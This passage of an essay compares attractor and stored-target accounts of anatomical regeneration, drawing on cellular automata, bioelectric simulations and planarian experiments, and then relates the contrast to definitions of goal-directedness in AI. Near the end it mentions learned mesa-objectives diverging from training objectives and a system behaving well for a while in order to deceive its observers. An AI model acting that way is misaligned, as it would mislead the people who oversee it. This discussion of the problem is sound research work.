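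When Kvalsund and Stovold erased part of the lizard, the picture always came back, but the hidden numbers did not always return to their original cycle. In one copy, they either came within about 0.0009 of it, on average, or settled into another cycle about 0.6 away. This is a little like the "cryptic" planarians, which look normal after octanol treatment but differ inside. In the automaton, the lasting hidden difference is a by-product of the injury, and both cycles maintain the same lizard. A hidden difference in a worm is therefore evidence of a changed target only if it also changes what the worm regrows, as it did in the cryptic worms.

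### Whether the weights are a stored target

The weights could be said to contain the target, but only in the sense that a genome does, because in general the only way to find out what they will grow is to run them. They persist when the lizard loses its tail, and different weights grow a different picture. They even have room for a copy of the picture, which consists of only 40 × 40 × 4 = 6,400 numbers.

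In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a network's weights that would stretch the picture it grows. They trained a network with 12,416 weights to grow a fish, froze it, and then trained two adjustments to the weights, one for width and one for height, each described by 320 numbers. Turning an adjustment up or down stretched or shrank the fish in that direction, even to sizes outside the training range. The same adjustments worked without further training on a lizard and a fire extinguisher, as long as the networks for those pictures were variations on the same base network.

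This result weakens the inverse-problem argument of Lobo and colleagues, who thought that only a part-by-part code could allow such specific edits. Here the code is a set of growth rules, and a small edit to them changes one feature and leaves the rest largely intact. The result does not refute the argument, because the researchers found these edits by training against pictures of stretched fish, which an injured deer cannot do, and because stretching a whole body is not like adding one tine to an antler. Hartl and colleagues also expect that two networks trained separately would have incompatible weights even if they behaved identically, so the edits do not amount to a general code for reading a form from its rules.

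### Automata with a dial

Other designs do supply a target while the pattern grows. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) gave their automaton a list of ten numbers, one for each of ten pictures, with a 1 for the desired picture and 0 for the rest. A second small network converts this list into a set of amounts, and at each step the simulation adds the same amounts to the hidden numbers of every living cell. The researchers trained the two networks together. A user can then change the list at any time, and a finished picture turns into the newly chosen one.

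The list works like a thermostat's dial, because changing it alone changes what the cells build. Anyone who knows the order of the pictures can read the list, and two grids can show the same picture while their lists differ. But the list only selects one of ten pictures, which takes about 3.3 bits of information, and the layout of each picture is still in the weights. Giving the second network the whole target picture instead of a list produced sharper results but required more than 100,000 extra weights. That version comes closer to a stored anatomy. However, the second network receives only the goal and not the present pattern, so any comparison between the two would have to take place in the cells.

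In another experiment, the goal was a direction of movement. A salamander moved up, down, left or right or stayed still according to the current goal, and it kept its shape for thousands of steps along routes not included in its training. When each cell had only a 75 per cent chance of updating at each step, the salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25 to 50 per cent, it lost some of its shape but still drifted in the right direction. Sudhakaran and colleagues conclude that the goal can guide the tissue even if it reaches only some of the cells. However, a cell that misses one step will usually update soon afterwards, so the test does not show what would happen if some cells never received the goal.

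A target can also start inside the tissue. In *EngramNCA* (2025), each cell has a private memory that its neighbours cannot detect, and at first only the seed cell's memory contains information about the form to grow.

### Organisms with a voltage map

*The Role of Bioelectrical Patterns in Regulative Morphogenesis* (Hansali and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes a simulation closer to the biological dispute. Its organisms are nine-by-nine grids of cells that exchange molecules through gap junctions. A cell's type depends on how many molecules it holds. The researchers also set a voltage for each cell, which the cell can use or ignore.

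The researchers compared three kinds of voltage pattern. In a direct map, the voltage at each place corresponds to the cell type that belongs there. An indirect map, such as a cross or a pair of triangles, does not obviously resemble the finished anatomy. A trigger is a uniform voltage that lasts for 20 steps. The organisms with a direct map had to turn a scrambled tadpole face into a normal one. Those with an indirect map or a trigger had to turn a uniform blue sheet into the three stripes of a French flag.

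Hansali and colleagues bred populations of 350 organisms for 250 generations instead of training them by backpropagation. In each generation, the 20% of organisms that came closest to the target after 100 steps produced the next generation. The researchers then tested about 20 evolved organisms of each kind and scored them out of 100. For the indirect maps, the table gives the range of average scores across four maps.

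| Test | Direct map (face) | Indirect maps (flag) | Trigger (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal development | 91 | 77–83 | 81 |
| Voltage map reset, or trigger removed | 0 | 31–52 | 58 |
| Unfamiliar starting anatomies | 65 | 1–20 | not tested |
| Map rotated at the start | 83 | 23–57 | not tested |
| Map rotated after step 100 | 22 | 0–13 | not tested |

The direct map behaves as a stored target should. Anyone can read the face from it, the organisms cannot develop without it, and rotating it at the start yields a rotated face, even though the organisms evolved with only one orientation. The map also produced some equifinality, which the organisms had not been selected for.

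The indirect maps show that cells can depend on a lasting voltage pattern without being able to reach the right form from a new starting point. Hansali and colleagues suspect that the limits of their learning method cause this failure, since many real animals succeed. Resetting half of an indirect map or adding noise to it killed some organisms, while others did nearly as well as before. Some trigger organisms built the flag with no trigger, so finding a voltage pattern in a tissue does not show that the tissue needs it.

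When the researchers rotated the direct map late, after step 100, most organisms did not rebuild themselves, though a few did, one of them with an average score of 83. An adult animal that ignores a change to its voltage pattern might likewise have used that pattern as a target earlier in life.

The comparison between kinds of map is less reliable, because only the face organisms had direct maps and only the flag organisms had the other kinds. Differences that Hansali and colleagues attribute to the map could come from the task instead. To separate the effects of map and task, they would need to evolve flag organisms with a direct map and face organisms with an indirect one.

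### A reward for being close to the target

A more serious complication is that the cells need energy to survive, and the simulation feeds them according to how closely the whole organism matches its target. Suppose that each update uses 0.8 units of a cell's energy. If the organism scores 90, each cell receives 0.9 units and its reserves rise by 0.1. If the organism scores 60, they fall by 0.2. The network receives the cell's present and previous energy, so its output can depend on whether the organism is close enough to the target. The flag cells get even more help, because one of their inputs is the current score of their own stripe.

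This arrangement comes from an earlier model in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023). That model also fed cells according to the tissue's progress toward a French flag, and it gave them the percentage difference between the size of their group and the target size of a stripe. If a stripe should have 27 cells and a connected group of one colour has 18, the error is 33 per cent. Pio-Lopez and colleagues argue that simple metabolic goals in single cells can scale up into an anatomical goal for the tissue. But the simulation already contained the anatomical goal, measured the distance from it, and sent that distance to the cells.

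In both models, therefore, the target determines which organisms reproduce, much as the lizard picture determines how the weights change in training. Unlike the lizard picture, it also affects the cells while they develop. Neither model is evidence that a comparator can evolve, because the designers built one into both.

The finding about the direct map is better supported, because a cell can use the map, but not a single score for the whole face, to determine whether it should become part of an eye or the mouth. Still, the collapse to zero after a reset exaggerates how much the map contributes, because badly formed organisms starve. The rotation test has a similar problem. All the organisms with a rotated direct map survived, which suggests that the simulation was also feeding them according to the rotated face. If flag organisms can do without their usual voltage pattern, they may be relying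 on the reward or the stripe score. A better-controlled experiment would keep the same breeding scheme but give every cell a fixed supply of energy and no score.

### Planarians on antidepressants

Hansali and colleagues also used their simulation to make a prediction about real worms. They reasoned that an antidepressant might weaken a tissue's response to its distance from the target, as it may reduce anxiety in a person. To imitate the drug, they stopped cells from losing energy and made the voltage of a few randomly chosen cells more negative. In 20 flag organisms that had evolved with a uniform voltage, changing five cells lowered the average score from 92.4 to 54.8. When the altered cells were all in its left stripe, one organism formed the normal flag in 67 per cent of runs and a second pattern in the rest.

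The researchers then kept trunk pieces of *Dugesia japonica* for three days in one of two antidepressants that act on serotonin, followed by a week in plain water. With sertraline, 31 per cent of 90 pieces grew no head and 4 per cent grew two. With fluoxetine, 17 per cent of 155 pieces grew no head and 8 per cent grew two. More than 500 untreated pieces all grew one head. Hansali and colleagues say these results validate the simulation.

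The effect on the worms is large and worth explaining, but it only weakly supports the model. The simulated tissues mostly developed blurred or incomplete stripes, whereas the worms had the wrong number of well-formed heads. In both cases development became less reliable, but many kinds of interference would cause that. Other drugs that disturb serotonin signalling were already known to produce two-headed worms in this species.

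The simulation also doesn't clearly show that a weaker response to the target caused the damage. When the researchers removed the energy loss and changed the voltage of only one cell, development was almost normal. The damage increased with the number of altered cells, so altered voltage seems to have been the main cause. Even without the energy loss, the cells would still receive information about the error if they continued to gain 0.9 units at a score of 90 and 0.6 at a score of 60.

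Hansali and colleagues make a better point by contrasting these drugs with treatments that block Wnt signalling, which reliably push worms toward extra heads. The antidepressants produced errors in both directions. A disturbed comparator could cause this, but so could a less reliable switch between head and tail, with some front wounds failing to grow a head and some rear wounds growing one. The worm experiment included head counts but no measurements inside the tissue, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

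### Measurements inside a repairing tissue

With a recording of every cell during repair, researchers might hope to recognize a comparator by how information moves. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) reports such recordings from eight lizard automata trained to regenerate. These automata have no target present when they run, so they show what repair looks like without one.

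Masumori and colleagues mainly measured transfer entropy, which is how much a cell's recent state improves predictions of a neighbour's next state beyond what the neighbour's own recent state provides. In an undamaged lizard, the net flow of information ran outward from a few especially active regions. Just after the researchers erased a small disc from the lizard, the flow near the wound turned toward the damage, while the flow farther away still ran outward. They call this inward flow "corrective".

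Repair also involved most of the body. The researchers blocked very small updates everywhere except within a certain distance of the wound. The wound had a radius of five pixels, but recovery suffered unless cells within 14 pixels, about 74 per cent of all living cells, could update freely. During recovery, the inputs to a cell carried more overlapping information about its next change, which might protect the repair against local errors.

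In the automaton, all this happens as the tissue returns to an attractor, and Masumori and colleagues interpret it that way. A biologist who saw the same pattern in an animal could easily conclude that the tissue was detecting an error, reporting it across the body and correcting it. Masumori and colleagues add that transfer entropy measures prediction, which need not reflect cause and effect. They did not measure any automaton with a supplied goal, and until someone makes the same recordings in both designs, nobody will know whether a stored target changes the flow of information in a recognizable way.

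Distance from the target picture is not a reliable clue either. According to *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026), an automaton growing a spider's web came closest to its picture after 35 to 40 steps, then moved slightly away before settling. Feedback controllers can overshoot, so a tissue that was reducing its distance from a stored picture could do the same, although it might be expected to stay at the closest point.

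Interventions can also mislead. Sudhakaran and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which researchers used a table of multipliers to alter the states of a trained automaton's cells, but not its weights. They had tuned the multipliers to produce a chosen change in the pattern, such as a new colour. The automaton had no stored goal to rewrite, and the information about the new colour came from the multipliers. If a biologist steered a tissue to a new form with a detailed, continuing treatment, it would be similarly unclear whether the treatment had rewritten a stored goal or supplied the information itself.

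## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

Two very simple simulated tissues can recover from damage in exactly the same way even though only one of them has a separate target. Each grows a structure that is *x* millimetres long. One tissue is a switch:

*dx/dt* = −*k*(*x* − 2) when *x* is below 5

*dx/dt* = −*k*(*x* − 8) when *x* is above 5

The 2 and the 8 are fixed results of its chemistry, like the balance between supply and loss at *a*/*k*. The other tissue has a dial:

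*dx/dt* = −*k*(*x* − *r*)

Here *r* is the level of some substance that an experimenter can change without touching the structure. Suppose *r* is 2 and *k*, which sets the speed of growth, is 1 per day. If someone cuts off the whole structure in either tissue, it grows back to 1.26 millimetres after one day and 1.90 after three, then levels off at 2.

### Results that fit both accounts

We cannot distinguish these tissues by whether they recover from damage or stop growing at the right size. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, compares a regenerating salamander limb to the loop that keeps a cell's acidity steady, with a set point, a measurement and an action, and notes that growth stops once the limb is complete. Such a loop would stop growth at that point, but the switch does too. A zebrafish fin may stop growing simply because a pool of cells runs out.

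A lasting change after a brief treatment doesn't tell the two accounts apart either. If an experimenter stretches the switch's structure to 6 millimetres and lets go, it grows to 8 and stays there. Turning the other tissue's dial from 2 to 8 also leaves a structure that stays at 8 millimetres.

*On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* starts from the observation that removing the head of a one-headed planarian and both heads of a two-headed one can leave the same arrangement of cells, yet the first piece regrows one head and the second regrows two. The visible anatomy of the piece therefore cannot determine how many heads grow back. But the signals left in the two pieces may differ, and a system with two attractors needs only a different starting state to reach a different result.

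### Six tests

Some other experiments would be more informative. In the table, "the attractor account" means the plain version, in which no separate part of the tissue specifies the final form.

| Test | Expected on the attractor account | Expected on the stored-target account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the future form from intact tissue | Measurements show at most which of the known forms is coming | A fixed code also predicts forms that nobody used to work out the code |
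| 2. Write an unfamiliar form | The body settles into a form within its usual repertoire | The body grows the chosen form and regrows it without further treatment |
| 3. Move the supposed store to another animal | The host keeps its own form, or the graft sets off a standard structure | The host regrows the donor's altered form |
| 4. Erase the store | The normal form returns if the growth machinery still works | Growth continues without reaching the normal form until someone restores the store |
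| 5. Vary the size of the error | Cell production follows the wound or the local amount of tissue | Cell production follows the difference between the present and specified anatomy |
| 6. Mix the stem cells of two species | Head shape depends on how the two kinds of cell interact | Old tissue imposes its own head shape, or cells with different targets conflict |

### Reading and writing a form

For the reading test, researchers would collect planarians that look alike, some untreated and some "cryptic" after octanol treatment. They would map each worm's voltage and record a prediction of how many heads its trunk would grow. Someone who had not seen the predictions would then cut the worms and count the heads that grew.

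Durant and colleagues did part of this test when they found a head-like voltage in the tails of cryptic worms that later grew two heads. A full test would also include cryptic worms that later grew one. In plain water, 77 per cent of cryptic worms regrow one head, so predictions from the voltage would have to be right more often than that to improve on always predicting one head.

Experiments that measure voltage would need to compare regions of the body, because where a head grows seems to depend on how each region's voltage compares with the rest. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) describes worms with two heads after treatment with ivermectin. The middle of these worms had the voltage that normally marks a future head, but heads grew only in the two regions where the cells were even less negative.

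A reading that was correct when taken could also become outdated. Durant and colleagues let trunks regrow in water for two days, by which time a tail gene was active at the rear wound, and then moved them to octanol for three days. By the fifth day, the gene's activity was no longer visible in three of ten worms and had weakened in another three.

Even accurate predictions might show only which basin a worm was in. Evidence for a stored target would be much stronger if researchers worked out a code from one- and two-headed worms and used it to predict a different kind of body, such as one with a head on its left side.

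The writing test could use the same worm. Researchers would list the forms biologists have seen in the species, choose one not on the list, and announce their choice. They would then impose the matching pattern for a few days, remove the treatment, and later cut the worm again in plain water to see whether the chosen form came back.

Two-headed worms would not qualify, because they have also been reported without treatment. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* cites a report of four in a single untreated culture of *G. dorotocephala*. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, very thin pieces of planarian sometimes grow two heads without any drug.

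The head shapes that resemble other species are not a clear success either. Emmons-Bell and colleagues saw no intermediate shapes, and the shapes of more closely related species appeared much more often. The treatment seems more likely to have pushed the worms into one of a few available basins than to have written a chosen shape.

Some experiments have come closer. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* describes a piece of planarian from behind the pharynx that grew four heads after researchers blocked its gap junctions and partly cut its nerve cords. McMillen and Levin describe frog embryos in which added potassium channels caused eyes to form as far away as the gut. But both experiments produced familiar body parts in unusual places. McMillen and Levin also accept that the voltage signal is too simple to specify the structure of an eye, so the experimenters chose only where the eye would grow,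 and its structure came from the embryo.

An unfamiliar form could wrongly suggest a stored target if the treatment continued during growth, since the treatment itself might supply the layout. The form might also be an attractor of the tissue that nobody had found. Choosing the form in advance makes this second explanation less likely, because a treatment that happened to push the tissue into an unknown basin would be unlikely to produce exactly the chosen form.

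### Moving and erasing the store

A graft should be able to carry a stored target from one animal to another if the grafted tissue contains enough of it. Researchers could graft trunk tissue from a two-headed planarian into an untreated worm, let it heal, then cut the worm and see what the host's own tissue regrows. Grafts from untreated donors would show the effect of the surgery alone.

Grafting has transferred immunity between planarians. In *Staphylococcus aureus Promotes Smed-PGRP-2/Smed-setd8-1 Methyltransferase Signalling in Planarian Neoblasts*, researchers took tissue from worms that had already had a bacterial infection, grafted it into worms that had not, and infected the hosts 15 days later. These hosts ended up with about 12 live bacteria each, compared with about 50,000 in hosts whose grafts came from uninfected donors. The graft gave no protection if the researchers had first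 killed the donor's neoblasts with radiation, which suggests that those cells carry the memory of infection.

The closest result for anatomy comes from axolotls. Skin grafted from the little-finger side of a limb keeps its identity, but that identity is only its original position on the limb.

A graft can also cause a large structure to grow without containing a description of it. *Induction of secondary axis in hydra revisited* reports that grafting the hypostome, the tissue around a hydra's mouth, onto other hydras of the same kind produced a second body axis in 217 of 229 cases. The simplest explanation is that the hypostome releases signals that organize the tissue around it. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* describes a similar effect in planarians. When a piece of the head is grafted into the tail region, a new head and pharynx appear, facing the wrong way.

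The planarian graft should therefore come from the middle of the trunk, and the donors should include worms with at least two different altered forms. A graft that acted only as a source of signals would probably cause the same structure to grow whatever the donor's history. If each host instead regrew its donor's form, that would be strong evidence that the graft had carried something specific to that form.

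Failure would be harder to interpret, because a small graft might lose its target in the same way as transplanted neural crest cells can lose their original gene activity. McMillen and Levin discuss these cells, which migrate through an embryo and help to build its face. When researchers move single cells to another level of the body, the cells take on the gene activity of their new neighbours, whereas groups of cells keep their original activity. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* suggests that many tissues record past experience in their electrical circuits. If so, a graft would contain only a fragment of the circuit.

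Erasing a store may be even harder, because the cells that hold the target may also do the growing. Radiation destroys the immune memory in planarian tissue by killing the neoblasts, which are also the worm's only source of new cells. Researchers would need a gentler method, such as bringing every cell to the same voltage for a few days. They would have to show that neoblasts still divided, migrated and matured afterwards. Finally, they would restore the original voltage pattern and check that the normal form returned, because otherwise damage to the worm could explain any malformation.

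Octanol may already have erased part of a stored target, if it breaks down a memory as Durant and colleagues propose. But most of the heads that grow afterwards are well formed, so octanol seems at most to have erased information about where heads belong. The simulated faces that collapsed after their voltage map was reset are not a clear example of erasing a target either, because badly formed organisms also lost their energy supply.

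Lobo and colleagues write that a deer's antler can regrow from its pedicle without its nerve supply, although it is smaller and lighter and has an altered shape. The nerves may hold part of a record of the antler's shape, or they may only promote growth. A deer whose antlers have regrown with an extra tine since an old injury would provide a better test. If cutting the nerves made the next antler grow without the extra tine but otherwise much as usual, the nerves would be a good place to look for the record.

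### Changing the size of the error

The work on eyes and pharynges partly carried out the fifth test. Removing a pharynx raised the production of pharynx progenitors, but removing an eye did not raise the production of eye progenitors. To separate the effect of the error from that of the wound, researchers could make the same incision in every animal and remove none, a quarter, half or all of an organ through it. They could also add surplus tissue. If a comparator works in both directions, this should reduce its response.

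The most demanding version of the experiment would also change the supposed target. If the target is 10 units of tissue and 6 are present, the error is 4. The error is also 4 if the target is 12 and 8 are present, so a comparator should give the same output in both cases.

Researchers would have to measure the organ's production and loss separately and find a signal that followed the difference between them, because measuring growth rate alone would not be enough. For example, a tissue without a comparator might make *a* units a day and lose as many as it currently has. If *a* is 10 and the tissue has 6 units, it grows by 4 units a day. If *a* is 12 and the tissue has 8 units, it also grows by 4, even though production and loss are both higher.

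A graded response could come from a mechanism simpler than a stored target. McMillen and Levin report that axolotl embryos compensate for both too many and too few neural crest cells, but cells could do this by responding to crowding. A flat response would not rule out a comparator either, because the response may already be at its maximum, just as a heater on full power gives the same output whether a room is 5 or 15 degrees too cold.

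Successful regrowth is a particularly poor measure of the response. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* lists an unsolved puzzle in which blocking an essential patterning mechanism disrupts large pieces of a worm, while small pieces often regrow normally. The small pieces are missing more of the body, so pieces with a larger error sometimes regrow better.

### Two species in one worm

*Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, from Levin's laboratory, proposes an experiment that would bring two possible targets into conflict, the rounded head of *S. mediterranea* and the head with cat-like ears of *P. felina*. A lead shield would protect half of an *S. mediterranea* worm while radiation killed the neoblasts in the other half. Researchers would replace the dead cells with neoblasts from *P. felina*, wait for the two kinds to mix, and cut off the head.

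The new head might match either species or fall somewhere in between. It might also never stop changing, because neither set of neoblasts could reach its normal form, as *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* explains. McMillen and Levin still describe this as a thought experiment and say that no existing model predicts the result.

The experiment does expose a gap in the field's understanding, but as it stands it would be a weak test of the two accounts. A rounded head could mean that the old tissue held a target or that the mixed cells had a rounded attractor. An intermediate head could be a compromise between targets or the ordinary result of mixed growth rules. Endless remodelling could also occur without a target, since some dynamical systems cycle forever.

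Replacing all the neoblasts would be more informative. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* notes that a single transplanted neoblast can restore regeneration to an irradiated worm, and *Pluripotency retention and exogenous mRNA introduction in planarian stem cells in culture* also describes transplants into worms that have no neoblasts of their own. Once the worm had renewed its tissues, nearly every cell would descend from the donor. If such a worm still regrew a rounded head, some state of the old tissue must have passed to cells with *P. felina* genes. That would be strong evidence of a record outside the genome, although researchers would still have to find it. A head with cat-like ears would show only that the donor cells determined the form, either through a target or through their ordinary interactions.

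There are hints that donor cells would determine the resulting form. Neoblast transplants have caused gonads to develop in planarians of an asexual strain. *Neural crest and the origin of species‐specific pattern* traces the long history of experiments that combine embryos of different species, and of the idea that neural crest cells carry a species' characteristic pattern. McMillen and Levin cite a case in which mouse neural crest cells formed teeth in chicken embryos.

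The choice of species also matters. *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms* compared head regrowth after cuts at five positions along the body. *D. japonica* and *S. mediterranea* regrew heads at least 80 per cent of the time at every position, while some other species often failed at certain positions. A rounded head might therefore mean only that *P. felina* neoblasts were slower or less reliable. Researchers should run the experiment in both directions, vary the proportions, and count the donor cells in the finished head. This will be difficult until they have better ways to culture neoblasts and give them lasting genetic labels.

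### Counting the forms a store can specify

The writing test can roughly measure how much a store can specify. Choosing between two alternatives takes one bit, and choosing among *N* takes log₂(*N*) bits. This count is a way to compare these cases, not an established measure in biology.

Suppose an experimenter can set *r* in the tissue with a dial to any whole number from 1 to 10, and the structure reaches each of those lengths. The dial holds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. The switch holds 1 bit, because its structure ends at 2 or 8 millimetres however the experimenter stretches or cuts it. The two tissues recover equally well from the same injury, but an experimenter can select ten end states with the dial and only two with the switch.

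The count is fair only if each form lasts after the treatment ends and the experimenter can choose it reliably. If each attempt to set one of the dial's ten lengths were equally likely to produce the intended length or the next one up (with 10 wrapping around to 1), the count would fall from 3.3 bits to 2.3.

Two-headed planarians hold 1 bit by this measure, since a trunk regrows either one head or two. Cryptic worms add a third hidden state but no third body form, so they do not raise the total. Lobo and colleagues also mention worms with three and four heads. If worms with one, two, three and four heads each reliably regrew their own number of heads in plain water, the total would be 2 bits.

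A fiddler crab's claws also hold one bit of information, which is whether the large claw is on the left or the right. An experimenter can set it only once, by choosing which claw to remove from a young male.

Each published antler case likewise shows about 1 bit, because it compares an antler with and without one new branch, but the count could be much higher. If injuries at ten different sites each led to an extra tine at the matching site, specifying one of the ten outcomes would take 3.3 bits. If each site could have an extra tine or not, independently of the others, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible antlers, and specifying one would take 10 bits. Systematically injuring antlers at different sites and comparing them with those of uninjured deer would show whether antlers are such a strong case.

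These counts are minimums. The results of existing experiments can be explained without assuming that a planarian holds a detailed description of its head, but it could hold one that nobody has learned to edit.

A high count would not prove the stored-target account either, since ten independent switches can also specify 1,024 forms. Working out the code and using it to produce forms that nobody had tried would be stronger evidence.

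### Is every store also an attractor?

A more basic objection applies to all six tests. A store has to keep its content despite small disturbances, so that content must itself be an attractor. Whatever the result, a supporter of the attractor account could add the store to the state space and describe the whole system as one larger landscape.

The tissue with a dial shows how this works. Its dial could hold ten settings if *r* changed as follows:

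*dr/dt* = −sin(2π*r*)

With this rule, *r* moves to the nearest whole number. If a disturbance shifts it from 3 to 3.2, it returns to 3, and if an experimenter pushes it to 3.7, it settles at 4. It is correct to describe the complete tissue as a system with ten attractors, one for each whole number from 1 to 10, with *x* equal to *r* in each.

No experiment could settle a dispute that was only about whether attractors were present, but experiments can show how the parts of the system affect one another. Suppose a dial *r* controls a structure *x*, the structure has no effect on the dial, and both are at 3. If an experimenter changes *x* to 7 and leaves *r* alone, *x* returns to 3. If the experimenter instead changes *r* to 7 and leaves *x* alone, *x* grows to 7.

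An experimenter can flip the two-gene switch out of its state with high *x* and low *y* either by removing most of *x* or by adding enough *y*. Each protein helps determine the level of the other, so neither is a separate record of where the other should end up. Both systems have attractors, but they respond differently when an experimenter changes one part at a time.

One-way influence alone does not show that something is a stored target, since temperature can affect an animal's size without the animal affecting the temperature. A store must also be part of the tissue, and its content must specify an anatomy through a code that researchers can learn. Over longer periods, the anatomy may also influence the store, as in Pezzulo and Levin's suggestion that a tissue records its form once growth has settled. Researchers would therefore need to make the comparison during a single round of regrowth.

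Some results should persuade supporters of the attractor account that a tissue stores a target. The evidence would be clearest if researchers could change a state of the tissue without altering the present anatomy, and thereby make animals grow any of several forms chosen in advance. Grafts that transferred those forms to untreated animals would strengthen the evidence. To show that the tissue also had a comparator, researchers would need to find a signal that tracked the difference between the stored and present forms.

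Supporters of the stored-target account should change their minds if a model with no stored target correctly predicted both the recoveries and the failures, including forms that nobody had yet seen. McMillen and Levin describe a small success of this kind in tadpoles. Altering the voltage of certain cells made either all of a tadpole's pigment cells behave like melanoma or none of them. Researchers fitted a model of the signalling steps to these results and used it to find a combination of treatments that it predicted would convert only some of the cells. The combination produced the first partly converted tadpoles in almost a decade of experiments. A comparable model of a planarian's head would have to predict the head's shape, when it stops growing, and which injuries it cannot recover from.

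Failed attempts to write a new form should count less against the stored-target account at first, because researchers may be using the wrong signal or code. They would be stronger evidence if researchers could control a tissue's voltage precisely, tried many patterns, and still got only the few bodies that the species already produces.

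## Two ways of saying that an AI system has a goal

Researchers who write about AI draw much the same contrast as the biologists. Some say a system has a goal if it reliably brings about the same outcome from many starting points. Others say something inside the system must represent the outcome and guide its behavior.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a definition of the broader kind. An "optimizing system" tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps moving toward the same targets when something disturbs it on the way. Flint notes that this closely resembles a dynamical system with an attractor. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414,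 whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A bottle cap doesn't meet the definition because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't return water that is already outside.

*Defining optimization* raises the objection that its definition covers even very simple attractors, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers would make the system robust to many more disturbances. It would also make the system "retargetable", because a microscopic change, such as altering a few of the robot's memory cells, could give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Being retargetable in this sense is close to what it means for a stored state in a tissue to be rewritable.

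Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, look at internal structure instead. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". When a trained network is an optimizer, they call the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, which the training process used to select the network. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one.

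### Four systems

A thermostat, together with its heater and room, is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, and turning the dial retargets it. The thermostat is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it applies one fixed rule and never compares options. It does have a stored target and a comparator, so their definition requires more than the stored-target account does in biology.

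The separated sea urchin cells that grew into whole larvae also fit Flint's definition. Flint discusses a tree, which can regrow after someone cuts it down at the base, and argues that it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Retargeting a grown tree would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. A fertilized egg is easier to retarget, since one edit reaches every later cell. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though, an embryo would be an optimizer only if its tissue somehow compared possible anatomies or steps of growth. Cells that simply followed a complete voltage map of the body would not meet that condition.

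A conventional chess program satisfies both definitions. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, and against weaker opponents it reaches checkmate from a wide range of positions. Reversing the sign of its scores would make it play to lose. A neural network that chooses each move in a single pass, with no explicit look-ahead, could beat the same opponents. It would be just as much an optimizing system, but an optimizer only if it had learned to search internally.

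A language model agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, letting it run commands and read the results. An agent asked to fix faulty software may succeed from many starting points, even if someone deletes a file halfway through. Changing a few words in the instructions gives it a different goal. The agent may also write out several plans and choose one, but that search and its goal are in the text. The agent's success does not show whether the network also searches internally for outputs that serve some objective of its own.

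### Judging by behaviour

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Adam Shimi argues that people worry about goal-directed systems because of what such systems might do, so researchers should first work out which behaviours count as goal-directed. In Shimi's view, even a structural definition matters only because the structure makes the system behave in certain ways. Shimi accepts that researchers will probably have to look inside a system to predict what it will do.

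If "behaviour" covers everything a system would do in every possible situation, this is hard to fault, since an internal difference that never showed in behaviour would have no practical effect. But people observe only a small sample of situations, and a system could behave well for a while to deceive them. Shimi answers that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but that doesn't much help anyone who wants to know the goal beforehand.

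*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses two kinds of abstract machine to show that classifying a system by its behaviour can give a different result from classifying it by its mechanism. One kind of machine can follow several paths at once as it reads its input, and the other follows only one. An engineer can build a single-path machine that behaves exactly like a many-path machine.

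*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the behavioural view by measuring how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that assumes a goal gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it.

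A thermostat that always switched the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one would also score 0.69 for each decision. A tissue without a stored target could score as high, so the measure cannot distinguish the two accounts. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions, while a system that pursues a goal nobody thought to measure may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence about goal-directedness, and think methods that examine the inside of a network could have advantages, especially when circumstances change.

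In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find problems with both the behavioural and the internal approach and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They may be right about the label "goal-directed", but experiments can still test whether changing one internal state leads a system to a different outcome, whatever people call that state.

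### Systems that would act differently

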